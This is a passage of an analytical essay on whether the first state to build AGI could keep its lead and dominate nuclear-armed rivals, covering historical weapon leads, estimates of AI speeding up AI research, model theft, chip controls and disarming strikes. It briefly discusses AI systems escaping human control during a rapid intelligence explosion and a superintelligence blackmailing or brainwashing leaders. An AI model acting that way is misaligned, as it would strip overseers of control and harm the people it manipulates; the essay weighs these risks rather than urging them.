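How long a lead lasted depended more on the rival's own industry than on anything else. Germany and the Soviet Union could start work on a new weapon as soon as they decided they needed it. Japan needed about fifty years because it had to build the industry first. China's long delay with stealth fits this pattern, since it caught up as it became the world's largest manufacturer. CNAS (2019), a defence research institute in Washington, warned that China might overcome American technological superiority even though the Soviet Union never had.

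Industrial capacity was not always enough to catch up, however. The Soviet Union had a large industrial base but never fielded a stealth aircraft. It invested in anti-aircraft missiles instead, and it collapsed eight years after the F-117 entered service.

Cheap countermeasures often made a lead less useful before rivals had caught up, as submarines did with British dreadnoughts and Russian jammers did with Excalibur shells. But the Gillis point out that a state that wants to project power still has to acquire the ships and aircraft. Coastal missiles can keep American carriers away, but they cannot protect a country's trade on the other side of the world.

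Countries in the lead rarely tried seriously to stop a capable rival. Britain did not attack the German fleet before 1914, and the United States did not attack Soviet reactors. Most successful efforts were against much weaker opponents, such as Egypt in 1841. The Allies did disarm two industrial great powers, Germany and Japan, after 1945, but had to defeat and occupy them first.

Nuclear weapons are a partial exception. Eighty years after Hiroshima, only nine countries have them, although many more could build them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 helped limit their spread, as did American promises to defend countries that didn't build them. But the Soviet Union and China, the rivals that mattered most to the United States, already had the bomb by 1968.

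These cases therefore provide little evidence about a country that has a large lead over an industrial rival and is determined to keep it by force. The United States came closest to this in the late 1940s and early 1950s, but it decided not to use force to keep its lead.

### The selection problem

None of these seven cases gave permanent control over a rival great power, but seven are too few to show that such control almost never happens. Even if they were a random sample, seven failures could not rule out a success rate of one in three. At a rate of 35 per cent, seven failures in a row would still happen about once in twenty tries, because 0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05.

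The sample is also far from random. Dreadnoughts, bombers and missile shields are famous partly because people expected so much of them and were disappointed. Calculating a real failure rate would require a list of every technology that informed people expected to bring dominance, including those that did. Nobody has such a list, and some of the successes would be hard to find because the winners may have destroyed the losers' records. For example, a kingdom that conquered its neighbour with new guns may have burned the archive containing the neighbour's warnings about them.

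The lags have a similar bias because they cover only weapons with a clear first version. Firearms, for example, improved gradually over centuries, so there is no clear date from which to measure a lag.

The claim that great powers always catch up is true mostly by definition. Historians use the term "great power" for states that can hold their own against the strongest, so a state that fails to respond to a new technology tends to lose the title. China had the largest share of the world's manufacturing in 1800, but it could not counter British steamers and guns in 1842 and is missing from later lists of the nineteenth century's great powers.

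A fairer method would be to list the strongest states before a technology appears and follow all of them. A list made in 1800 would include Britain, France, Russia, Austria, Prussia, the Ottoman Empire and China. Over the next century the first five remained great powers, with Prussia becoming the core of Germany. The Ottomans and China fell so far behind that other states took their territory or dictated their tariffs. Two failures out of seven is much more worrying than none, although industrialisation was a far bigger change than any single weapon.

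Sceptics have also been badly wrong. In 1921 battleship admirals had good reason to dismiss Mitchell's bombing of a ship, because it was anchored and empty. Twenty years later Japanese aircraft sank the British battleship *Prince of Wales* and battlecruiser *Repulse* in a few hours, while both ships were moving and firing back. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, told Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he spoke as an expert on explosives. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush told a Senate committee that an accurate rocket with a range of 3,000 miles would be impossible for many years, and that Americans could leave it out of their thinking. The Soviet Union flew one farther than that less than twelve years later. Bush's forecast of the Soviet atomic bomb had been among the best, and he did not habitually doubt new weapons.

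## Could the first state with AGI stay ahead?

The main reason to think that a lead in AI could grow, when leads in other weapons shrank, is that AI systems already do part of the work of improving AI. Battleships and stealth fighters cannot design their successors. Machine tools did help to make better machine tools, but people had to design them, whereas AGI could do the designing too.

The dominance doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe starts from the premise that the leader's better AI improves faster, so the gap keeps growing. Amodei wrote, in an essay supporting export controls on chips, that a "temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. Anthropic went further in a pitch deck it showed investors in 2023, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025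 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose that Norland, the invented country with the long-range gun, is now six months ahead of Sudland in AI, and both are doing research at the ordinary pace. Norland then builds AI that makes its research ten times faster. In the next six months, it makes as much progress as it would previously have made in five years, while Sudland only reaches the point at which Norland sped up. Sudland then builds the same AI and speeds up too. It is still six months behind, but that gap now amounts to five years of progress at the old pace.

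AI can improve a lot in five years. In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, which often failed at simple arithmetic. By 2025, the company's o3 model scored as well in programming contests as the 175th best of 150,000 human contestants.

The table shows five ways the story could continue. It measures Norland's lead in months of progress at the ordinary pace, starting when Norland speeds up.

| | Start | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months | Calendar lag after 18 months |
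|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research stays ten times faster | 6 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 6 months |
| Research keeps accelerating, doubling its pace every six months | 6 | 60 | 120 | 240 | 6 months |
| Norland's research falls back to the ordinary pace after a year, and Sudland's does so at the same level | 6 | 60 | 60 | 6 | 6 months |
| Norland hits a ceiling after a year | 6 | 60 | 60 | 0 | None |
| Sudland steals Norland's model after a year and has it working two months later | 6 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 2 months |

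Norland's lead in ability grows without limit only if research keeps accelerating. Even then, Sudland gets everything Norland has six months later. That delay grows only if something slows Sudland down, such as a shortage of chips or an attack on its laboratories.

Even if the lag stayed constant, Sudland could still lose if Norland needed less than six months to use its better AI to find a way to shut down Sudland's programme.

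No one knows how much more capable Norland's AI would need to be than its rivals'. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbering AI systems by level of capability. People who favour racing seem to assume that at some level a country can dominate everyone one level below. But the country might need to be at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15, in which case a small lead would be enough only if research accelerated a great deal.

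### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a decisive lead did not require an intelligence explosion. He assumed that AI would change the world roughly as the Industrial Revolution did, only 10 to 100 times faster, with many companies and countries taking part. He thought that since that revolution began, a country 30 years ahead of all the others could have conquered them. At the faster pace, the lead it needed would shrink to between three years and about four months. Technology companies often have leads that long. He also thought a company could keep its ideas secret for a few years more easily than nineteenth-century Britain could guard a whole economy.

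Kokotajlo later found a mistake in his argument that none of his critics had caught. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, written for a retrospective on the best posts of 2019, he explained that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 36 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival discovers 12 a year, it needs three years to catch up. If faster progress lets it discover 120 a year, it needs less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would then need 360 secret ideas.

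Kokotajlo compared the two competitors to identical cars joining a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If each accelerates with its own engine, the distance between them grows but the time gap stays at three seconds, which is what happens to Norland and Sudland. If 90 per cent of the leading car's acceleration instead comes from a strong wind blowing on both cars, representing published research and everything else both sides can use, the distance grows only slightly and the time gap shrinks sharply. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

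This correction reverses most of the argument. In the comments, Kokotajlo agreed that a strong automatic force works against a decisive lead whenever many groups contribute to progress. He still thought such a lead was "probably" more likely with AI than in the past, because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research. He guessed that a single company might gain one if it was doing about 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research when a multi-year acceleration began.

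The correction matters less for a large state than for a company. The United States does far more than a tenth of the world's AI research, so much of the progress that others benefit from is its own, and it could stop sharing it. Christiano, who doubted that a company could gain a decisive lead over the world, told Kokotajlo that a major power might well pull ahead and eventually win a war easily.

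Kokotajlo still defends his claim that a 30-year lead would have been enough, but it is the weakest part of his remaining argument. Nobody can check it, because no industrial state has been 30 years ahead of all the others. The nearest case may be Afghanistan in 2001, where the Taliban fought largely with Soviet weapons from the 1980s or earlier, and the United States still did not gain lasting control.

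### How much AI speeds up AI research

Research can keep accelerating only if AI improves AI enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) made a rough estimate of whether it does. They ask whether there would be a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

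Their test multiplies three quantities:

1. **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. It has roughly tripled each year, and so has the total effort going into research. The ratio of the two growth rates is therefore about 1.
2. **The effect of efficiency on ability.** Each tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. In the units of the model, this gives a value of about 6.5.
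3. **The effect of ability on research.** Since AI agents that write code came into use, each extra point on the index has made AI research about 9 per cent more productive.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. These estimates give

1 × 6.5 × 0.09 ≈ 0.6.

Reaching 1 would require each point to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent instead of 9. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

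The answer depends heavily on the inputs. One estimate has algorithmic efficiency rising tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research is about 2.1 and the product is about 1.2, just over the threshold. The return could also be lower than calculated. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of effort is producing less.

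The 9 per cent figure is the least reliable of the three because it comes from engineers' estimates of their own productivity. Technical workers in one survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic staff testing the Claude Mythos Preview model put the gain at about four times. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has found that such estimates are unreliable. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an Anthropic risk report, raised this problem and added that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI could do all of the research.

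Two of the economists behind the calculation call it "very loose" in METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a short note on their paper. They discuss several reasons an acceleration might not last, but find none overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid one. That seems right, because a figure of 0.6 with this much uncertainty is weak evidence against an acceleration in the next few years.

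Fast progress would not prove that the first state could stay ahead either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one used for epidemics. If the number is 0.6, an improvement leads to another 60 per cent as large in the next generation of models, then one 36 per cent as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original gain. If it is 1.2, each improvement is larger than the last. The number can rise above 1 before anyone notices faster progress, and increased spending by companies can make progress fast while the number is still below 1. A government watching a rival from outside could therefore miss the moment when a growing lead became possible.

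### Evidence from inside the companies

AI developers have begun to publish figures on their own use of AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, and its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a chart reproduced by Willison (2026).

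These figures show heavy use, but they don't measure how much faster AI is improving. Eight times as much code does not necessarily lead to eight times as many discoveries, and some of it may be code nobody would have bothered to write by hand. People also have to check the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the slower parts take up most of the time.

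METR tried a more direct test, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Volunteers had been competing to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent gain in speed took a person about 16 hours, worth about $2,500. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. At the human rate, $10,000 would pay for a gain of about 4 per cent. The AI models made only small contributions.

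The test was hard because people had already found the easy improvements, which may be the kind AI is mostly limited to at present. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but gets only the low-hanging ones. If this is right, AI would give researchers a burst of quick gains and then leave them with the difficult work. It would also give the leader less of an advantage, because a follower with similar AI could make the same gains a few months later.

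### Why an acceleration might stop

Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to help with some parts of training a model much more than others, which would produce what they call growth spurts. Suppose that training needs two processes, each using half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, the total needed would fall only by half. Progress would then slow until AI could improve the other process. Some processes also have a limit on how much they can improve. A program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using the rest.

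Other shortages could have the same effect. Researchers have to test their ideas on computers. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. A million automated researchers would be of limited use if they all had to wait for the same machines. High-quality data might also run short.

Anthropic considers a stall in progress unlikely because its measurements show no sign of flattening, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. This is fairly weak evidence that a lead would keep growing, because progress that will level off can look exponential until it nears the ceiling.

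An acceleration might also be confined to AI research. Programmers can check within hours whether a change makes training cheaper, so AI can practise this work repeatedly. Checking whether a battle plan would succeed is harder. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI could improve faster and faster at optimising AI without doing so at other useful work. A state in this position would be years ahead on its laboratories' tests but perhaps only months ahead in anything useful in a war.

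### How far behind the followers are

Leads between AI companies have been short so far. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and other American companies took about a year to match it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used model that reasoned at length before answering. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a comparable model four months later. Rivals took longer than this to match all but one or two of the seven weapons in the previous section, though a new AI model is a smaller step than an atomic bomb.

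Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives model ratings based on people choosing the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. As in chess, the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. The last column shows this prediction, calculated with the standard formula.

| Company | Rating, March 2026 | How often Anthropic's model should win |
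|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | – |
| xAI | 1,495 | 51% |
| Google | 1,494 | 51% |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 53% |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 58% |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 61% |

The prediction in Anthropic's old pitch deck was about the period after the 2025 and 2026 models, so it may still come true. But in March 2026 nobody was far enough ahead to make that look likely.

The top four companies in the ratings are American and the next two are Chinese, so American companies can overtake one another every few months without the United States losing its lead. A state's lead may therefore last much longer than any company's, if the state can use its companies' best model.

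The best model that anyone can download trailed the best closed model by 0.5 per cent in August 2024 and by 3.3 per cent in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI. The gap is still small, but it widened while AI was doing more and more AI research. Companies keeping more of their work secret could also explain the widening.

These comparisons may understate the leader's advantage. People judging short answers may not notice which model is better at research. The ratings also cover only models that companies have released. Spending on agents at OpenAI rose sharply in late July 2026, and Willison's best guess is that its staff had just gained access to the model released in September as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI's researchers worked with it for more than a month before their rivals could. A month matters little at the ordinary pace of research, but if research ran ten times faster,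 a month would produce most of a year's progress.

### Theft, distillation and staff

A rival can shorten the lag by stealing the trained model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a widely used scale with five levels of security, of which only the fifth can stop the best-equipped governments. Outsiders generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 4 or 5 would take much longer than a few months. Kokotajlo says that security experts at leading companies have told him the Chinese government has probably penetrated them already. His account is second-hand and the experts may not know, but it suggests that they doubt their own companies' defences.

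A stolen model would be much more useful to a thief than the stealth-fighter designs that Chinese hackers took, because a model is a file of numbers, and a copy works as well as the original on suitable chips. The thief would get the results of the leader's research without having to understand how the leader produced them. The thief would need that understanding to build the next model, although the stolen model might help.

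Rivals can also learn from a model without spying or breaking in. In distillation, a developer asks another company's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that American companies have accused a competitor of doing this through ordinary paid access. A distilled model is usually an imperfect copy, and its developer can only copy what is already on sale. But the leader can stop distillation completely only by refusing to sell access. It would then lose the income that pays for its chips, and competitors that kept selling might overtake it.

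Ideas also spread through published papers and people changing jobs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that many of the most advanced models were free to download. They took this as evidence that no all-out race had begun. A government determined to keep its lead could restrict both, as Britain tried to do with its textile workers. It might have more success than Britain, because it would need to watch a few thousand people instead of a whole industry. If AI systems did most of the research, even fewer people would know the latest methods.

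Faster progress would also make some of the usual kinds of leak less useful. If an engineer leaves Norland's laboratory and takes six months to settle in at Sudland's, his knowledge will be as outdated as if he had been away for five years at the old pace. Stealing the model itself avoids this problem if the theft is quick.

### What chips would change

The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. Amodei has argued strongly for such controls, and Anthropic's proposal to keep China 12 to 24 months behind depends mainly on them.

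The growth rates Cunningham and colleagues collected allow a rough check on that range. Suppose Sudland has a tenth of Norland's computing power but learns every new method as soon as Norland does, and algorithmic efficiency triples each year. With no more chips, Sudland would need about two years to train a model as good as Norland's present one, because 3^2.1 ≈ 10. If its stock of chips grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has, it would need about one year. Controls that completely stopped that growth would double the lag, and real controls would lengthen it less. Secrecy about methods would also lengthen the lag.

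Chips would matter even more once AI did the research, because the researchers would run on chips. In the example of theft, Sudland gets Norland's model working when it is 20 ordinary months behind, and both countries then advance ten ordinary months every calendar month. If Sudland instead has half as many chips as Norland, and this halves the speed of its research, it falls another five ordinary months behind every calendar month. A year after getting the stolen model to work, it is 80 ordinary months behind, and its calendar lag has grown from two months to eight.

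This is the strongest version of the growing-lead argument, because it does not require research to keep accelerating and theft does not defeat it. But the leader must keep its advantage in chips for years and use it to speed up research. Nobody knows how much additional chips would speed up automated research. An attempt to measure how far researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The leader would also rely on its factories and export controls as much as on its AI, so it would resemble an older industrial power more than the idea of self-improving AI suggests.

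### Whether the leader would still be in control

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give other reasons why a large lead would be hard to get. They argue that adding computing power and data improves AI less and less, so the leader has to work harder than those catching up. They concede that better algorithms might avoid these diminishing returns if each generation of AI found even better ones. A state that expected to fall hopelessly behind could also sabotage the leader's data centres or attack them with missiles.

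They reply differently to the idea of an intelligence explosion. They accept, for the sake of argument, that one might happen and might put one country's AI far ahead of everyone else's. But a government has a decisive strategic advantage only if it controls the AI. The faster AI systems build their own successors, the less time people have to check whether the new systems will do what they are told. A country could therefore lose control of by far the most powerful AI in the world and be unable to use it to dominate anyone.

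This does not show that a leader would lose control. AI might help people check other AI, and a country well ahead of its rivals could slow down and still be in front. But slowing down uses up the lead. If Norland spends four months of its six-month lead making sure its new AI is safe, Sudland will be only two months behind when Norland resumes, unless Sudland stops to make the same checks.

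## Could an AGI lead be used to dominate a nuclear-armed rival?

Suppose Norland's lead over Sudland has grown to several years of ordinary progress, and Norland still controls its AI. Sudland has 200 nuclear weapons, some on submarines and some on trucks. To impose its will, Norland would have to destroy those weapons or make them useless before Sudland could fire them. Writers who expect AGI to bring dominance think Norland could do this, but several scholars of war and nuclear strategy think it probably could not.

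### The case for dominance

Aschenbrenner gives the most detailed version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, and Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar one. Together they make five claims:

1. Superintelligence would speed up all weapons research at once. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists getting through a century of military progress in less than a decade.
2. Better sensors would find the rival's hidden weapons, including mobile launchers and the quietest submarines.
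3. The leader could then destroy them, perhaps with millions of mouse-sized drones that slip across the border. It might also hack the systems that carry orders to fire.
4. Missile defence would stop whatever was left, because robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.
5. All this would happen before the rival had superintelligence too. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would bring complete dominance, and that mere months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion.

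His first claim is meant to explain why superintelligence would differ from past military technologies. A country that falls behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles can make up for it with other weapons, but he thinks a country without superintelligence would be behind in everything.

Aschenbrenner's main precedent is the Gulf War of 1991. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be worth as much. But Biddle showed that Iraqi mistakes explain much of the one-sided result. The coalition also stopped short of Baghdad, and Saddam Hussein ruled for another 12 years. And Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so we can't infer from the war whether a lead could disarm a nuclear power.

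According to *The Manhattan Trap*, AI would provide a decisive military advantage only if it produced an extremely rapid leap in military capability and undermined nuclear deterrents. Katzke and Futerman assume both conditions, without arguing that either will hold, to show that a race would be dangerous even if its supporters were right that the winner would gain such an advantage.

Hendrycks and colleagues allow for a lesser advantage, which they call "subnuclear dominance". A cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's power grid and other infrastructure would give its owner great influence but leave the victim's nuclear weapons intact.

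### Destroying every weapon at once

The fullest reply is the political scientist James Fearon's *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Fearon uses "AGI" to include superintelligence, so he means his objections to apply to both.

A disarming strike has to destroy submarines, trucks, aircraft and buried stores at nearly the same time. Fearon counts thousands of steps, any of which could fail. He does not see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success, because nobody can test the whole operation in the real world.

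A calculation shows why testing matters. Suppose a strike has 1,000 steps, all of which must work, and each works with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of complete success is then *p*¹⁰⁰⁰.

| Reliability of each step | Chance that the strike succeeds |
|---|---|
| 99.99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 37% |
| 99% | About 1 in 23,000 |

Norland would need to know whether each of its steps worked 99.9 or 99.99 per cent of the time, and finding out would take thousands of realistic trials per step.

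Norland could improve its odds by attempting every step in two different ways. If each way fails 1 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, both fail only once in 10,000 times, and the strike as a whole succeeds 90 per cent of the time. This is the best argument for Aschenbrenner's millions of drones. But extra drones do not help when all the attempts fail for the same reason. For example, a submarine that Norland does not know about will survive however many drones Norland has.

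Sudland could also make the task harder without having AGI. It could build decoys, or choose patrol routes by tossing coins in a closed room. Fearon points out that no intelligence could predict the tosses, because it would lack the information needed. He adds, crediting a colleague, that if the oceans did become transparent, the nuclear powers could move their missile submarines to lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai, out of reach of anti-submarine forces.

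An article from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that AI might one day find submarines from tiny changes in water temperature or from their wakes, but that it would also help hide them. Underwater robots could imitate a missile submarine, changing their signatures as they moved, and software could insert false images into a satellite feed. The article predicts that any lead in this contest would be brief and hard to measure while it lasted.

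Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, makes a stronger claim in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Fearon summarizes. He argues that a disarming strike depends on sensor fusion, which means combining readings from many sensors into one picture, and that this may be too hard for any computer, even a quantum one. The number of ways to match up the readings grows extremely fast. If three sensors each detect the same 20 vehicles, there are (20!)², or about 6 × 10³⁶.

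This argument proves less than it seems to, because computers often find good answers to problems that are intractable in the worst case when the cases that come up in practice are easier. For example, even simplified versions of protein structure prediction are intractable in theory, yet AI now predicts most structures well. Unlike a protein, however, Sudland can try to avoid detection by adding decoys until the problem really is hard. Geist's limits are therefore better evidence that decoys would help than that no strike could ever work.

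### Sensors that already threaten hidden forces

Some scholars think that, even without AGI, nuclear forces are becoming vulnerable to counterforce attacks, which target an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. Countries have traditionally protected these weapons by putting them in strong concrete silos or by hiding them. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that more accurate weapons have made silos less effective and better remote sensing has made hiding less effective.

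Accuracy matters more than explosive power against a silo. The distance at which a warhead's blast can crush a silo grows only with the cube root of the warhead's power, so halving its typical miss distance helps as much as making it eight times more powerful.

Submarines are the most disputed part of the argument. In their exchange with Lieber and Press, *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder et al., 2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that the original article gave no valid technical reason to think American missile submarines were in danger. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) takes the risk more seriously, because new sensors and large-scale data analysis might expose submarines. It suggests that states could strengthen their deterrents, rely more on defences, or negotiate to keep each other's second-strike forces safe.

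Fearon makes his claim only about countries with "well-postured nuclear forces", so he and Lieber and Press could all be right. A few missile trucks in a small country are much easier to find than Russia's submarines, trucks, silos and bombers. But a decisive strategic advantage requires dominance over all rivals, so the leader must be able to disarm even the best protected one.

### Shields, hacking and smuggled bombs

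A perfect missile defence would make a perfect first strike unnecessary, but Fearon considers the defence even harder to achieve. Hypersonic missiles and weapons in partial orbit can change course unpredictably, and a rival that feared hacking could program its missiles before launch and send them no further signals. The rival could also attack without missiles, by releasing underwater drones near ports or by hiding small nuclear devices in the other country long before any war. Fearon doubts that smuggling bombs would be impossible, given the huge volumes of drugs that traffickers move. He notes that Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia to hit its airfields in 2025.

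Hidden bombs would be a dangerous way to restore deterrence. The other side might find one, or an agent might lose control of it, and either could start the war the bombs were supposed to prevent. Sudland would also need time to put them in place. Fearon's countermeasures are much more reassuring if Sudland has several years' warning rather than a few months'.

The main protection he describes against hacking is the air gap, the separation of a computer from all outside networks. Nuclear command systems already rely on air gaps to a large extent. Where they have to use radio, he thinks encryption and random codes printed on paper could keep the link secure. Air gaps can fail, though. Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, reached computers that were not connected to the internet, probably on a memory stick. But as Fearon points out, hacking a command system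 would only disable it temporarily. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before somebody repaired the system.

Fearon admits he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the other country's leaders. But he objects that if we may credit AGI with any power that physics allows, no defence is possible and there is nothing left to discuss. Rendall and colleagues, writing about AI that escapes human control, reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses, for example, were hard to imagine before modern medicine. When discussing disarming strikes, they suggest that people guessing what a superintelligence could do might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

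The gorilla comparison is a good reason not to be certain that Fearon is right, but it gives no reason to think a strike would probably succeed. It also creates a problem for Norland, because if people cannot understand how the strike would work, Norland's leaders would have to risk their cities on a plan they could not check.

### Winning without disarming

Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling, in which the stronger side could throw the weaker. Nuclear weapons made it more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more may win even if it is weaker. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but the United States has been unable to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Even if AGI made a country's economy ten times larger, that country could not safely invade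 a nuclear-armed rival.

Dominance below the nuclear level could still be useful against countries without nuclear weapons, or in disputes over territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. Fearon concedes that a state would gain a lot, at least briefly, if its AI could disable enemy communications and sensors while protecting its own. He worries that China might use better targeting in an attack on Taiwan. Winning such a war could be dangerous, because the losing side has the strongest reason to use nuclear weapons. Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) that preventing nuclear use during conventional wars would be much harder than most analysts believed.

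Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that AGI would make even conventional victories easy. An AGI might find the best available plan, Weisiger argues, but that plan would still be a gamble. Germany defeated France in 1940 partly by deceiving it about where the main attack would come, and French and British generals could have cut off the German army if they had understood the plan sooner. New weapons also prompt countermeasures, from jammers to the simple nets that both sides in Ukraine use against drones. Because armies destroy so much of each other's equipment, the side with AGI would be limited by how fast it could replace its losses.

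Finally, Weisiger points out that the United States failed to impose the governments it wanted on Iraq and Afghanistan, although it had more than enough military power. He doubts that AI propaganda would solve this problem, because people who suspected that a foreign AI had written it might resist even harder.

Occupation could be much easier with the tools Aschenbrenner fears a dictator could use: millions of robot police, surveillance of everybody, and nearly perfect lie detectors to identify the disloyal. European empires depended on local soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, and collapsed when too many of them stopped cooperating. Robot police could not go on strike or join a nationalist party. If Aschenbrenner is right about what such machines could do, we can infer little from the occupations of Iraq and Afghanistan about how long Norland could rule a conquered country, though Norland would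 first have to conquer it and build the robots.

### From a design to an arsenal

A design for a perfect submarine detector is useless until somebody builds it. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, classes AGI as an information technology, which can have military effects only when states connect it to hardware or infrastructure. Fearon adds that a new weapon needs factories and that its users must then learn to fight with it. All this involves thousands of small decisions by people with different interests and information.

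The P-51 fighter shows how long it can take to bring a new weapon into use, even in wartime. Its makers built the first airframe in a little over three months in 1940, but the P-51 did not begin escorting American bombers over Germany until December 1943, partly because it needed a better engine. AGI might have suggested the engine at once, but factories would still have had to make it, and pilots would still have had to learn to fly the aircraft.

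Testing is harder to speed up when it has to happen in the physical world. Norland could practise finding its own submarines, and simulations could replace some of the trials at sea. But Sudland's submarines make different sounds and operate in different waters, so Norland would have to spend time near them to find out how well the detector worked on them.

Aschenbrenner argues that robots would overcome production delays by building factories that build more robots. How much this helps depends on how fast production can grow. Suppose Norland makes 1,000 interceptors a year and wants a million, or 5,000 for each of Sudland's 200 weapons.

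| Growth in production | Time to build a million interceptors |
|---|---|
| 30 per cent a year | About 21 years |
| Doubling every year | About 9 years |
| Doubling every three months | About 3 years |

Aschenbrenner thinks whole economies might grow by tens of per cent a year, which is closest to the first row. Arms production can grow much faster than the economy if a government diverts resources to it. American aircraft production, for example, roughly doubled each year from 1940 to 1943. Doubling every three months would require robots that could build mines, power stations and chip factories far faster than any industry has. Even at that rate, Norland would need about three years, and Sudland could probably see the factories from space and start its countermeasures.

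Software is the exception, since Norland could copy a hacking program to thousands of computers in minutes. Aschenbrenner's scenario for a lead of a few months therefore relies on hacking, along with smaller drone swarms and biological weapons. Such a lead might let Norland disrupt Sudland's armed forces, but it would be too short to build most of the other weapons he describes.

### Stopping a rival's AI programme

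Norland might instead leave Sudland's nuclear weapons alone and try to stop Sudland from ever building superintelligence. This is the last step of the dominance doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe. Norland would have to find every serious AI project in Sudland, shut each one down by hacking, force or threats, and prevent anyone from starting again.

Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They expect this to produce "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which any state that tries to dominate the others with AI can expect them to disable its project. If this is right, Norland could sabotage Sudland's project, but Sudland could also have sabotaged Norland's before the lead became large. Permanent control requires sabotage to be easy for the leader and hard for everyone else. Better AI might give the leader this advantage, because the same skills help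 with attacking and defending networks.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that cyberattacks would be enough. Norland could bomb Sudland's data centres, but Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing research that looked harmless. They think either might take the risk if it became obvious that the other's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

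Chips offer a less violent method. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher writing in the same collection as Fearon, discusses chips that exporters could switch off remotely if a buyer broke agreed safety rules. He wants to use them to enforce common standards, but a dominant state could use them to keep rivals behind. This would work only while the rivals depended on its chips, and Aschenbrenner himself expects China to be able to make enough good AI chips of its own within a few years.

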